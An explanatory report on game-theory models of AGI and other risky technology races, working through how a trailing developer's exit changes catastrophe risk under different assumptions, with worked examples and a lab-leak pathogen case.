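# The value of a trailing developer dropping out of a risky technology race

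## What it means to quit a race whose dangers everyone shares

In a technology race, several developers, usually firms or states, compete to be the first to build something powerful. Some of these technologies could also do enormous harm, and not only to the people who build them. Most writers on the subject have artificial intelligence in mind, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Much of the reasoning would apply equally well to a new class of weapon. Writers usually ask how fast the developers go and how much safety they give up along the way. A narrower question is how the danger changes when a developer that is behind drops out.

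Suppose two developers are working towards AGI, and the one that is a year behind permanently closes its programme. This could reduce the danger because fewer developers are racing, or it could make little difference because the trailing developer was going to lose anyway. Which is true depends on where the danger was coming from and what the leader does once nobody is behind it. The direct effect of the departure is the change in risk if the leader carries on as before. The response is the further change in risk from the leader speeding up, slowing down or taking more care.

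A developer a year behind can still be in contention. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. With only two developers, that gives the leader about a 71 percent chance of winning and the other about 29 percent. Gan fitted the figure to an illustrative scenario, and the contest in the model is over a commercial prize rather than over who finishes first, so these odds are at best a rough guide to a trailing developer's chances.

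### Leaving, slowing, pausing and selling

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, define an AGI race as a contest between teams (firms, government laboratories, inventors) to invent the first AGI. They distinguish this from an ordinary arms race, in which opposing forces hurry to field new weapons that may happen to use AI. The leader is the developer most likely to finish first. A trailing developer is a firm or state that is still in the race but less likely to win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, make the same distinction between states, which they call the technology leader and the laggard. The frontier is the most advanced system in existence. The leader usually owns it, though a developer with a slightly weaker system and far more money might be more likely to finish first.

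Exit means permanently ending work towards the technology, though the developer can stay in business and keep its existing products. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a similar definition in its model, where a firm that stops can never restart but continues to earn money from what it has already made.

Slowing down differs from quitting because the developer still finishes. Gan describes a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. The lab slows down by cutting the share that goes to stronger models. In his scenario, halving this share from 50 to 25 percent only extends the time to finish from 18 months to about 22, partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

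A developer that pauses cuts its speed to zero but can resume later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paused firm keeps its capability and can restart at any time, so its rivals still have to take it into account. In Gan's model, a paused lab can also continue safety research while it accumulates chips, so it would return with more computing power than it had when it stopped.

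A developer might instead sell itself to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) recommends mergers as a way to reduce the number of teams, and a merger does remove one team, just as quitting does. But after a sale the buyer still uses the staff, machines and unpublished know-how to pursue the same goal, whereas a clean exit takes them out of the race. Real exits may well be less clean than the definition implies, and they resemble a sale to the extent that researchers from the closed programme take jobs with the leader.

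### A catastrophe that reaches those who left

A shared catastrophe harms every developer, whichever one caused it, and everyone who never took part. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write of a "disaster" affecting all states. A developer that quits the race therefore remains exposed to the risk, unlike a firm that leaves an ordinary risky business. As the economist Wioletta Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway."

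A developer in such a race faces three possible outcomes: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues score the developer's own safe win as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. On that scale, R is the value to the developer of a rival's safe win. R may be close to 1 between friendly competitors and close to 0 between bitter enemies, and it would be negative for a developer that preferred a catastrophe to its rival's win.

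In many race models, developers do not share the dangers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race over a fixed number of rounds in which each developer either follows safety procedures or ignores them. Following them takes time and money. A developer that ignores them moves faster, for example at one and a half times the speed, which would take it through a 100-round course in about 67 rounds, but it risks a setback that wipes out its accumulated gains. The chance of a setback is proportional to how often the developer ignores the procedures, so if always ignoring them carries a 60 percent chance, ignoring them half the time carries 30 percent. In the main version of the model, the setback hits only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues treat shared setbacks as an extension in their supporting information.

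Recent experiments still use private harm of this kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players run a race in which unsafe moves add to the risk for the player who makes them, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same kind of game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the standard models in older investment theory similarly limit the damage, assuming that an investor whose project fails loses at most the money sunk into it.

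The effect of quitting depends heavily on whether harm is private or shared. If an accident harms only the developer that causes it, a reckless developer can make itself safe by leaving, but this protects nobody else. If harm is shared, a developer that leaves is still exposed to the risks the others take, though everyone else may benefit from its absence.

### Where the danger arises

A developer may gain by quitting a race whose dangers everyone shares, but that depends on who is producing the danger, which we can't tell from the fact that everyone shares the harm. Modellers have made three different assumptions about who produces it, and the same exit can look valuable under one and nearly pointless under another.

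Winner-only risk is the assumption that only the system deployed by the race's winner can cause the catastrophe. Similarly, when several engineering firms compete for a contract to build a bridge, some of the designs may be dreadful, but the city builds only one, so only that one can fall down. Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption. In their model, the winning team has a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its system turns out well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' carelessness affects the risk only if it pushed the winner to be careless too.

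The usual defence of this assumption is that the first system could defeat any later one or keep it from appearing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes this of the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and Naudé and Dimitri suppose it of the first AGI. This is a strong claim about a technology nobody has built. It also concerns what happens after someone wins, so it does not rule out an earlier accident at a losing developer. The essay's author grants in a comment that the analysis changes if a loser's system can also cause the catastrophe.

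Every-contestant risk is the assumption that each developer can cause the catastrophe while it races, regardless of who wins. A developer that drops out therefore removes one source of danger, like a group of campers putting out one of several fires in a dry forest, any of which could burn it down. Gan's model makes this assumption, since each lab's research adds to the total hazard.

Frontier-only risk is the assumption that the danger depends only on the most advanced system. If several crews are drilling in one field above a pocket of gas at an unknown depth, only the deepest drill can strike it. A crew at 50 metres adds no risk if another has already passed 80 without trouble. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe their danger in much the same way, as though disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown threshold, whether or not a rival is close behind.

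Under winner-only risk, the exit of the developer that was a year behind has a direct effect only because that developer might have won, and the size of the effect depends on whether its system would have been more or less dangerous than the leader's. Under every-contestant risk, its exit removes one source of risk. Under frontier-only risk, its exit has no direct effect unless the developer would at some point have overtaken the leader and pushed the frontier further. In all three cases, the leader may also respond to the exit.

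Real cases are probably less clear-cut than these assumptions. A developer might risk an accident during its own research and create a further risk if it wins and deploys the technology. Every-contestant reasoning would then apply to the first part of the danger and winner-only reasoning to the second.

### Hazard rates and probabilities

Winner-only risk can be a single chance of catastrophe on the day the winner switches its system on. The other two assumptions usually spread the danger over time, so the models use the hazard rate from survival analysis, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12.

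H is not itself a probability. To turn it into one, cut the period into a large number n of short slices, each carrying a hazard of H/n. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner this product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

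P = 1 − e^(−H)

When H is 0.10, the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. When H is 0.20, it is 18.1 percent, a little less than double, because the second 0.10 adds risk only in the 90.5 percent of cases where the first did not cause a catastrophe. H and the probability are nearly equal when H is small but differ widely when it is large. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

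H is convenient to work with because hazards, unlike probabilities, can simply be added. Two developers that each contribute 0.10 contribute 0.20 together, and so does one developer that contributes 0.10 this year and 0.10 the next.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. A developer that quits ends its step hazard at once, but the state hazard of its existing systems continues if it leaves them running.

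The other refinement accounts for speed, because a developer with a high hazard rate may also be fast, which could end the race and the exposure to its dangers sooner. The accident-to-progress ratio divides a developer's hazard rate by its rate of reaching the goal. A developer with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year and a 20 percent yearly rate of reaching the goal has a ratio of 0.1.

### Where the question comes from

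Economists studied races long before anyone included a risk of catastrophe in them. The patent-race models of Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) related the number of firms in a market to how hard and how fast they pursue an invention. Later work by Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) let firms watch each other's progress, and so examined how firms leapfrog each other and how falling behind discourages them. In these models, the worst outcome for a firm is to spend its money and lose.

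A second ingredient came from contest theory, which supplied a formula that turns each competitor's effort into a chance of winning. Gan's odds of 2.5 to 1 come from a formula of this type. Naudé and Dimitri used a related model, the all-pay contest, in which everyone bears the cost of competing but only the winner collects. Fudenberg and Koh count two earlier pieces of work on quitting among the predecessors of *Racing to Ruin*. One is the war of attrition, a model introduced by the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1974, in which each side hopes the other will give up first. The other is a 1986 study of how firms leave declining industries.

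Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced into models of technology races a disaster that would harm every competitor. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued their model as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016 as *Racing to the precipice*. Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model or disputes it.

Mainstream economists took up the subject in 2026, while the heads of AI companies were saying publicly that they would prefer a slower race if their rivals slowed down too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, examine when competing firms choose to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh, in two papers, study when firms stop and how fast they go, and Gan studies how much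 of their computing power labs put into the race.

Most of this work varies the number of contestants or their speed, which is related to exit but not the same. Gan, for instance, compares races among two, three, four and five identical labs. None of these labs trails the others, so the comparison cannot by itself show what would happen if the weakest lab dropped out.

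## Exit when only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe

Under winner-only risk, the total risk is an average over the possible winners. To work it out, multiply each developer's chance of winning by the risk its system would carry if it won, then add up the results. For a leader L and a trailing developer T:

Total risk = (chance L wins × risk if L wins) + (chance T wins × risk if T wins)

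The direct effect of an exit is to pass one developer's chances of winning to those who stay.

Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time and the trailing developer wins the other 20 percent. The leader's system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The table gives the total risk for three levels of risk in the trailing developer's system.

| Risk if the trailing developer wins | Total risk before exit | Total risk after exit |
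|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 9% | 10% |

In the top row, the leader contributes 8 percentage points of risk and the trailing developer 4, for a total of 12. If the trailing developer exits, the leader is certain to win, and the total falls to the leader's own 10 percent. In the bottom row, the trailing developer is more careful than the leader, so its exit makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

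These effects are small because the trailing developer probably wasn't going to win. Even if its system were certain to cause a catastrophe, its exit would cut the total risk from 28 to 10 percent. A developer with a 2 percent chance of winning could not lower the risk by more than 2 percentage points by dropping out.

With three developers, the effect of one quitting also depends on who gains its chance of winning. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. For the second developer, the figures are 25 percent and 30 percent, and for the third, 15 percent and 20 percent. The total risk of catastrophe is 16.5 percent. If the third developer quits and its chance of winning passes entirely to the leader, the total risk falls to 15 percent. If it passes entirely to the second developer, perhaps because that developer hires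 the third's engineers, the total risk rises to 18 percent.

### Whether the trailing developer would be the more dangerous winner

A developer that is behind does not always cut corners, even though it has a reason to. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that gain technical knowledge by chance over time. In each period a state can wait or deploy, and the closer it pushes the technology to the limit of what it knows, the more likely it is both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that is far behind usually holds back, because cutting corners would hardly improve its chances of winning. A capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy deploys too early, and it would take more care if it caught up. A laggard's exit would therefore matter more if it were strong and hostile than if it were hopelessly behind, because the exit would remove a dangerous possible winner.

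Some experimental evidence suggests that people gamble when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 players. When both players in a pair had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of switching to unsafe development by about a quarter. However, this finding was exploratory, made after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and barely significant (p = 0.048). It lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices, and it did not hold for players who had just played unsafe. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it.

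In the same experiment, the winners had on average played unsafe more often than the losers, as expected given that unsafe moves were faster. This affects how we should estimate a trailing developer's risk. If the developer wins mostly when it plays unsafe, the system it wins with will be more dangerous than its usual conduct suggests.

The same reasoning applies to the leader, which may be ahead because it has taken less care. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so the least careful developer may build it first. In that case the trailing developer is the careful one, as in the bottom row of the table. Similarly, in some versions of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public developer improves matters by entering the race.

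Winners may also differ in how they use a system that works. Naudé and Dimitri worry about a terrorist group or hostile state having an AGI, and about a winner that keeps all the benefits for itself. Counting only catastrophes leaves out these differences. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 to the world, a safe win by the leader 0.6, and a safe win by the trailing developer 1. In the top row of the table, the expected value of the race is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or about 0.59. If the trailing developer quits, the expected value falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely.

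### A model in which the leader always wins

When a trailing developer drops out, the leader may change how carefully it works. In the main case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a trailing team's exit has a large effect on the winner's caution and no effect on who wins. This report has so far assumed that the leader carries on exactly as before, which means an exit could only change who wins.

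Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses its level of safety s, the chance that its system works safely if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's win at R = 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

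The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore prefers to undercut the leader if

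s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues report this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain the same formula as a special case of a more general model and also give the second team's choice, (1 − e) times the leader's.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and it values a 0.8 chance of its own success more than the 0.5 it gets from a rival's success. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The second team chooses 0.2, which gives both teams a score of 0.5, and the leader narrowly wins. The risk of disaster is 60 percent, even though the more capable team wins.

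### What the second team's exit does

Armstrong and colleagues do not study exits, so the results below on exit and return are new calculations from their payoffs. If the second team leaves and nobody else is in the race, the leader can't lose. Its payoff is then s, so it chooses full safety. In the example, s rises from 0.4 to 1 and the risk falls from 60 percent to zero. The exit has no direct effect, because the second team was never going to win, so the whole improvement comes from the leader's response.

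In general, the exit lowers the risk by 1 − Δ/e. The reduction is largest when the two teams are nearly level, and it is zero when the second team is at least e behind, because the leader then chooses full safety even without the exit.

More enmity makes an exit more valuable. If the two teams in the example saw a rival's success as no better than a disaster, e would be 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the exit would remove an 80 percent risk. But the second team would put no value on the safe win its exit made possible. Officials might come close to this attitude. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities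 above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The size of the leader's response also depends on whether it can increase safety gradually. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead lets governments choose only between pausing, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a level of 0.85 (a 15 percent risk). If both states are racing and only the winner's system is dangerous, the trailing state's exit does not reduce the risk unless the leader responds by pausing.

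### Only the closest rival's exit matters

If a third team joins the race 0.35 behind the leader, with the same enmity of 0.5, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.4 while the second team is 0.2 behind. The third team has no reason to interfere, because it would have to lower its own safety level to 0.05 to win, and winning at that level is worth far less to it than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win.

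| Teams that quit | Gap to closest remaining rival | Leader's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Third only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second only | 0.35 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Second and third | None left | 1 | 0% |

The third team's exit doesn't change the risk while the second team stays, but it lowers the risk by 30 points once the second team has left. The second team's exit is also worth more if the third has already left. If the leader quit, the second team would take over with a lead of only 0.15 and choose a safety level of 0.3, so the risk would rise even though fewer teams were racing.

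The second team's staff could undo part of the benefit by joining the third team. If they brought it to within 0.25 of the leader, the leader would choose 0.5 instead of 0.7. If they instead joined the leader and stretched its lead over the third team to 0.45, the leader would choose 0.9.

The closest rival matters most only if all the teams have the same enmity. When enmities differ, the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity determines the leader's safety level, and that rival can be a distant but hostile one. Suppose the third team's enmity is 1. Its ratio is then 0.35/1 = 0.35, below the second team's 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.35. The second team's exit would not change the leader's safety, but the third team's would raise it slightly, to 0.4.

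### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over many races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When all capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the average risk, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a risk of 42 percent for two teams, 53 percent for three and 67 percent for five.

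Going from three random teams to two lowers the average risk from 53 to 42 percent. This is like removing one of the three at random, and the effect depends on which team leaves. If the second team always left, the average risk would fall to about 19 percent. If the third team always left, or the leader did, it would stay at 53 percent. The whole drop to 42 percent therefore comes from the races in which the second team leaves.

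Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms, but with a different argument. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Because the pool is fixed, the resources of a firm that disappears pass to the others, so the model fits a merger better than a clean exit.

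The pattern changes when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Weak teams take the most risk because they can win only against other weak teams. When capability matters a lot, more teams can reduce the average risk, since the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

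A trailing team can still make the race safer by leaving. The best team remains, and the formula implies that it will take more care once it knows it has fewer rivals. With e = 0.5, a leader with a capability of 2 chooses a safety level of about 0.67 against four rivals and 0.8 against three, if it learns nothing new from the exit about how strong the others are. Even the exit of a team that is far behind helps here, because the leader never knew how far behind that team was. An exit has no effect if the leader doesn't notice it.

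Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a second case from the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader can race hard against a rival that is barely competing, and could presumably do the same against one that had stopped without announcing it.

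Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. No team can then tell that it is trailing, so the question of whether a trailing team should leave hardly arises. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how reliably the better performer wins. In a high-enmity example, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous only when small advantages matter a great deal.

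### When the trailing developer might get lucky

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Research involves more luck than that, and Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for it with a number they call decisiveness, m. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the constant 2.718 rather than enmity.

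When m is small, the two developers have nearly equal chances of winning. As m grows, the better performer becomes certain to win and the model turns into the earlier one. The paper describes an m of 5 as moderate and 10 as high.

They do not calculate the effect of an exit, but their equations can be solved for the same two-team example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The table separates the direct effect from the response.

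| | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trailing state's safety | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Risk with both in the race | 15% | 51% | 60% |
| Risk after exit, leader unchanged | 11% | 47% | 60% |
| Risk after exit, leader responds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When luck plays some part in the race, the trailing state could win and would be a more dangerous winner than the leader, so its exit has a direct effect of about 4 or 5 points. The response still has a larger effect, at 11 points when m is 5 and 47 when m is 10. Luck also makes the exit less valuable overall, because both states are more careful from the start when cutting corners is unlikely to decide the race, which leaves less danger for an exit to remove.

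Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to states that differ in how much they fear a disaster, and suggest that autocracies may fear it less than democracies. In that case, a democracy chooses less safety against a rival that cuts corners than against another democracy. Such a rival might therefore relieve more pressure by dropping out than a careful one would.

### Why the exit might not last

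If the second team can come back, the leader's extra caution gives it a reason to do so. Suppose the leader has relaxed to full safety. The second team can now return and win with a safety level just under 1 − Δ, which is worth 1 − Δ to it. Staying out is worth 1 − e. Returning therefore pays whenever

1 − Δ > 1 − e, which means Δ < e.

Its exit was useful under exactly this condition. If the second team was at least e behind, it has no reason to return, but its exit also made no difference.

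In the example, the second team gets 0.5 by staying out and 0.8 by returning before the leader can react. A surprise return would let it win with a 20 percent risk of disaster, well below the 60 percent of the original race. If the leader noticed and went back to a safety level of 0.4, the second team would get only 0.2, so returning is better than staying out only if it is secret or very fast. But a leader that expects a return will keep its safety at 0.4, as if the second team had never left, and the exit will achieve nothing.

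The possibility of a return also matters in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh derive a ceiling on how far rational firms will push a dangerous technology. Their argument depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If firms can restart, the threat that a rival will do so can keep a race going past that ceiling. A leader might try to make staying out more attractive by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, as in the pact in *The IAEA Solution*.

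### What the model leaves out

The fall in risk from 60 percent to zero depends on the assumption that precautions have no drawback except hurting a team's position in the race. Under this assumption, a leader with no rivals has no reason to hurry. A real developer might still hurry because it is impatient for profits or believes that the technology will save lives. Gan separates the pressure to race into several parts, and one of them, the preference for having benefits sooner, applies even to a developer with no competitors. If impatience held a lone leader to a safety level of 0.7, the second team's exit would cut the risk from 60 to 30 percent. At a safety level of 0.4, the exit would not reduce the risk.

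Organisations may also keep racing out of habit. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. We can't infer from a single case how often this happens, but it is evidence against the idea that a leader becomes perfectly careful as soon as its rival is gone.

Staying in the race also costs a trailing team nothing in this model, since it doesn't choose how much to spend. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams pay to compete. If each team wants the best chance of winning it can afford, only the strongest invests. Weaker teams drop out anyway, so a public promise to quit would change nothing. If the strongest team cares about profit instead, it may invest less, and a weaker one may find it worthwhile to stay. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a model in which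 states choose how much to spend might help explain why most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

There is also no benefit to waiting here, whereas in the model of Choi and colleagues a firm may hold back from deploying AI to learn from its rivals' experience. A trailing developer that waits for this reason might put little pressure on the leader, in which case its exit would matter less than the gap between them suggests.

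The largest omission is the danger from the losing teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it by letting the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. In the version where neither state knows its own capability, this change leads both to take fewer precautions, because each now shares the benefit of its care with its rival.

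## Exit when every contestant adds to the danger

Under every-contestant risk, even a developer with no chance of winning can cause the catastrophe. Suppose two developers work for a fixed period, perhaps until a ban takes effect, and each has a cumulative hazard of 0.10 over that period. If one quits at the start, the combined hazard H falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the risk of catastrophe falls from 18.1 to 9.5 percent, regardless of which developer would have won. The effect is larger if the trailing developer is the careless one. If its hazard were 0.15 and the leader's 0.05, its exit would cut the risk from 18.1 to 4.9 percent.

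The value of an exit also depends on how dangerous the others are. If those who stay have a combined hazard of H₁ and the leaver has a hazard of H₂, the exit lowers the probability of catastrophe by

e^(−H₁) × (1 − e^(−H₂)).

A developer's exit lowers the total risk by the chance that the others cause no catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the leaver would have caused one. A developer with a hazard of 0.10 lowers the risk by 8.6 percentage points by leaving if one similar developer remains, but by only 3.9 points if nine remain. Each exit therefore makes the next one more valuable.

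This arithmetic assumes that the developers' accidents are independent and that one developer's exit doesn't change how long the race lasts.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Both assumptions are fairly reasonable for laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. An accident in one laboratory doesn't affect the chance of an accident in another, and the others stay open when one team publishes a result. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated the chance that at least one laboratory would release a virus that could start a pandemic.

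They began with American laboratories registered to hold especially dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, four workers in high-containment laboratories caught infections that their laboratories failed to detect or report. Klotz and Sylvester count each as an escape, because the infected worker went home. An average of 292 laboratories operated over those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years and a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. If p is this yearly rate, the chance of at least one escape from N laboratories in Y years is

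1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y).

For ten laboratories working for ten years, the formula gives a risk of 18 percent. The cumulative hazard is 100 laboratory-years at 0.002, or 0.20, the same as for the two developers above. Klotz and Sylvester do not calculate the effect of closing one laboratory, but by their formula it would cut the risk from 18.1 to 16.5 percent. A table in Klotz (2015) puts the risk for 30 laboratories at 45 percent.

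The arithmetic is correct, but the rate is based on only four infections. By the usual statistical standard, four infections are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent, which would put the risk from ten laboratories over ten years between roughly 5 and 40 percent. Klotz and Sylvester also note that their rate is too low, because they had to divide infections from one class of laboratory by the number of laboratories in three classes.

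Klotz (2019), in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, repeated the exercise with records from 2003 to 2017. He found ten clear cases in 4,067 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.246 percent, and at least 14 facilities worldwide doing the riskiest influenza research. These figures imply a 16 percent chance of an escape within five years. But when he used incident reports to the US National Institutes of Health instead, the chance was between 68 and 87 percent, and he could not explain the difference.

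The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose team altered H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals, objected that such estimates ignore the extra precautions at laboratories like his. Klotz's 2015 table gives the rate implied by Fouchier's analysis as one escape per million laboratory-years, which would reduce the ten-year risk from 30 laboratories to 0.03 percent. Fouchier concluded that a laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Some experts found this implausible, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, because SARS viruses alone had escaped at least five times in 20 years. Klotz now calls an estimate he made in 2012 out of date. In a 2016 analysis for the US government, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific questioned whether anyone can estimate the absolute risk accurately, because data on human error are so sparse.

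The share of the risk removed by closing one laboratory is less uncertain than the total risk. If ten laboratories are equally dangerous and an escape is unlikely, closing one removes about a tenth of the risk, whether Klotz or Fouchier is right about the rate. The share shrinks only when the danger is very high. In Klotz and Sylvester's worst case, each laboratory has a 2.4 percent chance of an escape per year, which makes an escape from ten laboratories within ten years 91 percent likely. Closing one would lower this only to 89 percent.

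Precautions at every laboratory can reduce the danger more than closing one laboratory. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42 percent of simulations. Testing workers once a week lowered this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers isolated. If we combine these results with Klotz and Sylvester's rate of escape, ten laboratories have about an 8.1 percent chance of starting such an outbreak within ten years. Closing one laboratory would reduce this to 7.3 percent, while weekly testing at all ten would reduce it to between 3.9 and 5.8 percent.

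### When the first success ends the race

If a technology race stops when somebody succeeds, a developer's exit removes one source of accidents but can also prolong the race, which exposes everyone to the risk of accidents from the remaining developers for longer.

The simplest way to include both effects is to give each developer a constant accident rate a and a constant success rate s. Economists have long treated success this way. In Loury's patent races, as *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains, each firm's invention arrives at a random time, and firms that invest more can expect it sooner. Here a catastrophe can arrive first. Let A be the sum of all the developers' accident rates and S the sum of their success rates. The chance that the race is still running after t years is e^(−(A + S)t), and the chance of a catastrophe in the next instant is A times the length of that instant.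 Adding this up over all future instants gives the chance that catastrophe comes before success:

P = A/(A + S)

The race lasts 1/(A + S) years on average, so P is also the total accident rate multiplied by the average length of the race. An exit lowers the accident rate but lengthens the race, so P falls only if the accident rate falls by a larger factor than the average length grows.

To find out when it does, divide the top and bottom of the formula by S, which gives P = (A/S)/(1 + A/S). This rises with A/S, so an exit lowers the risk exactly when it lowers A/S. If the leaver's own rates are a and s, the condition is

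(A − a)/(S − s) < A/S.

As long as somebody else could still succeed, S − s is positive, and we can multiply both sides by S(S − s):

AS − aS < AS − As

Cancelling AS leaves aS > As, or

a/s > A/S.

An exit therefore reduces the risk only if the leaver's accident-to-progress ratio is higher than the group's. The group's ratio is the average of the individual ratios, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Under winner-only risk, an exit similarly helps if the leaver would be a more dangerous winner than average, provided its chance of winning is split among the others in proportion to their own chances.

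Suppose the leader has an accident rate of 0.02 a year and a success rate of 0.20, which gives it a ratio of 0.1. On its own, it would have a 9.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before it succeeds, and the race would last 4.5 years on average. The table shows what happens when three different rivals quit.

| Rival | a | s | Ratio | Average length before exit | Risk before exit | Risk after exit |
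|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.4 years | 13.8% | 9.1% |
| Identical | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.3 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Equally fast but safer | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.3 years | 7.0% | 9.1% |

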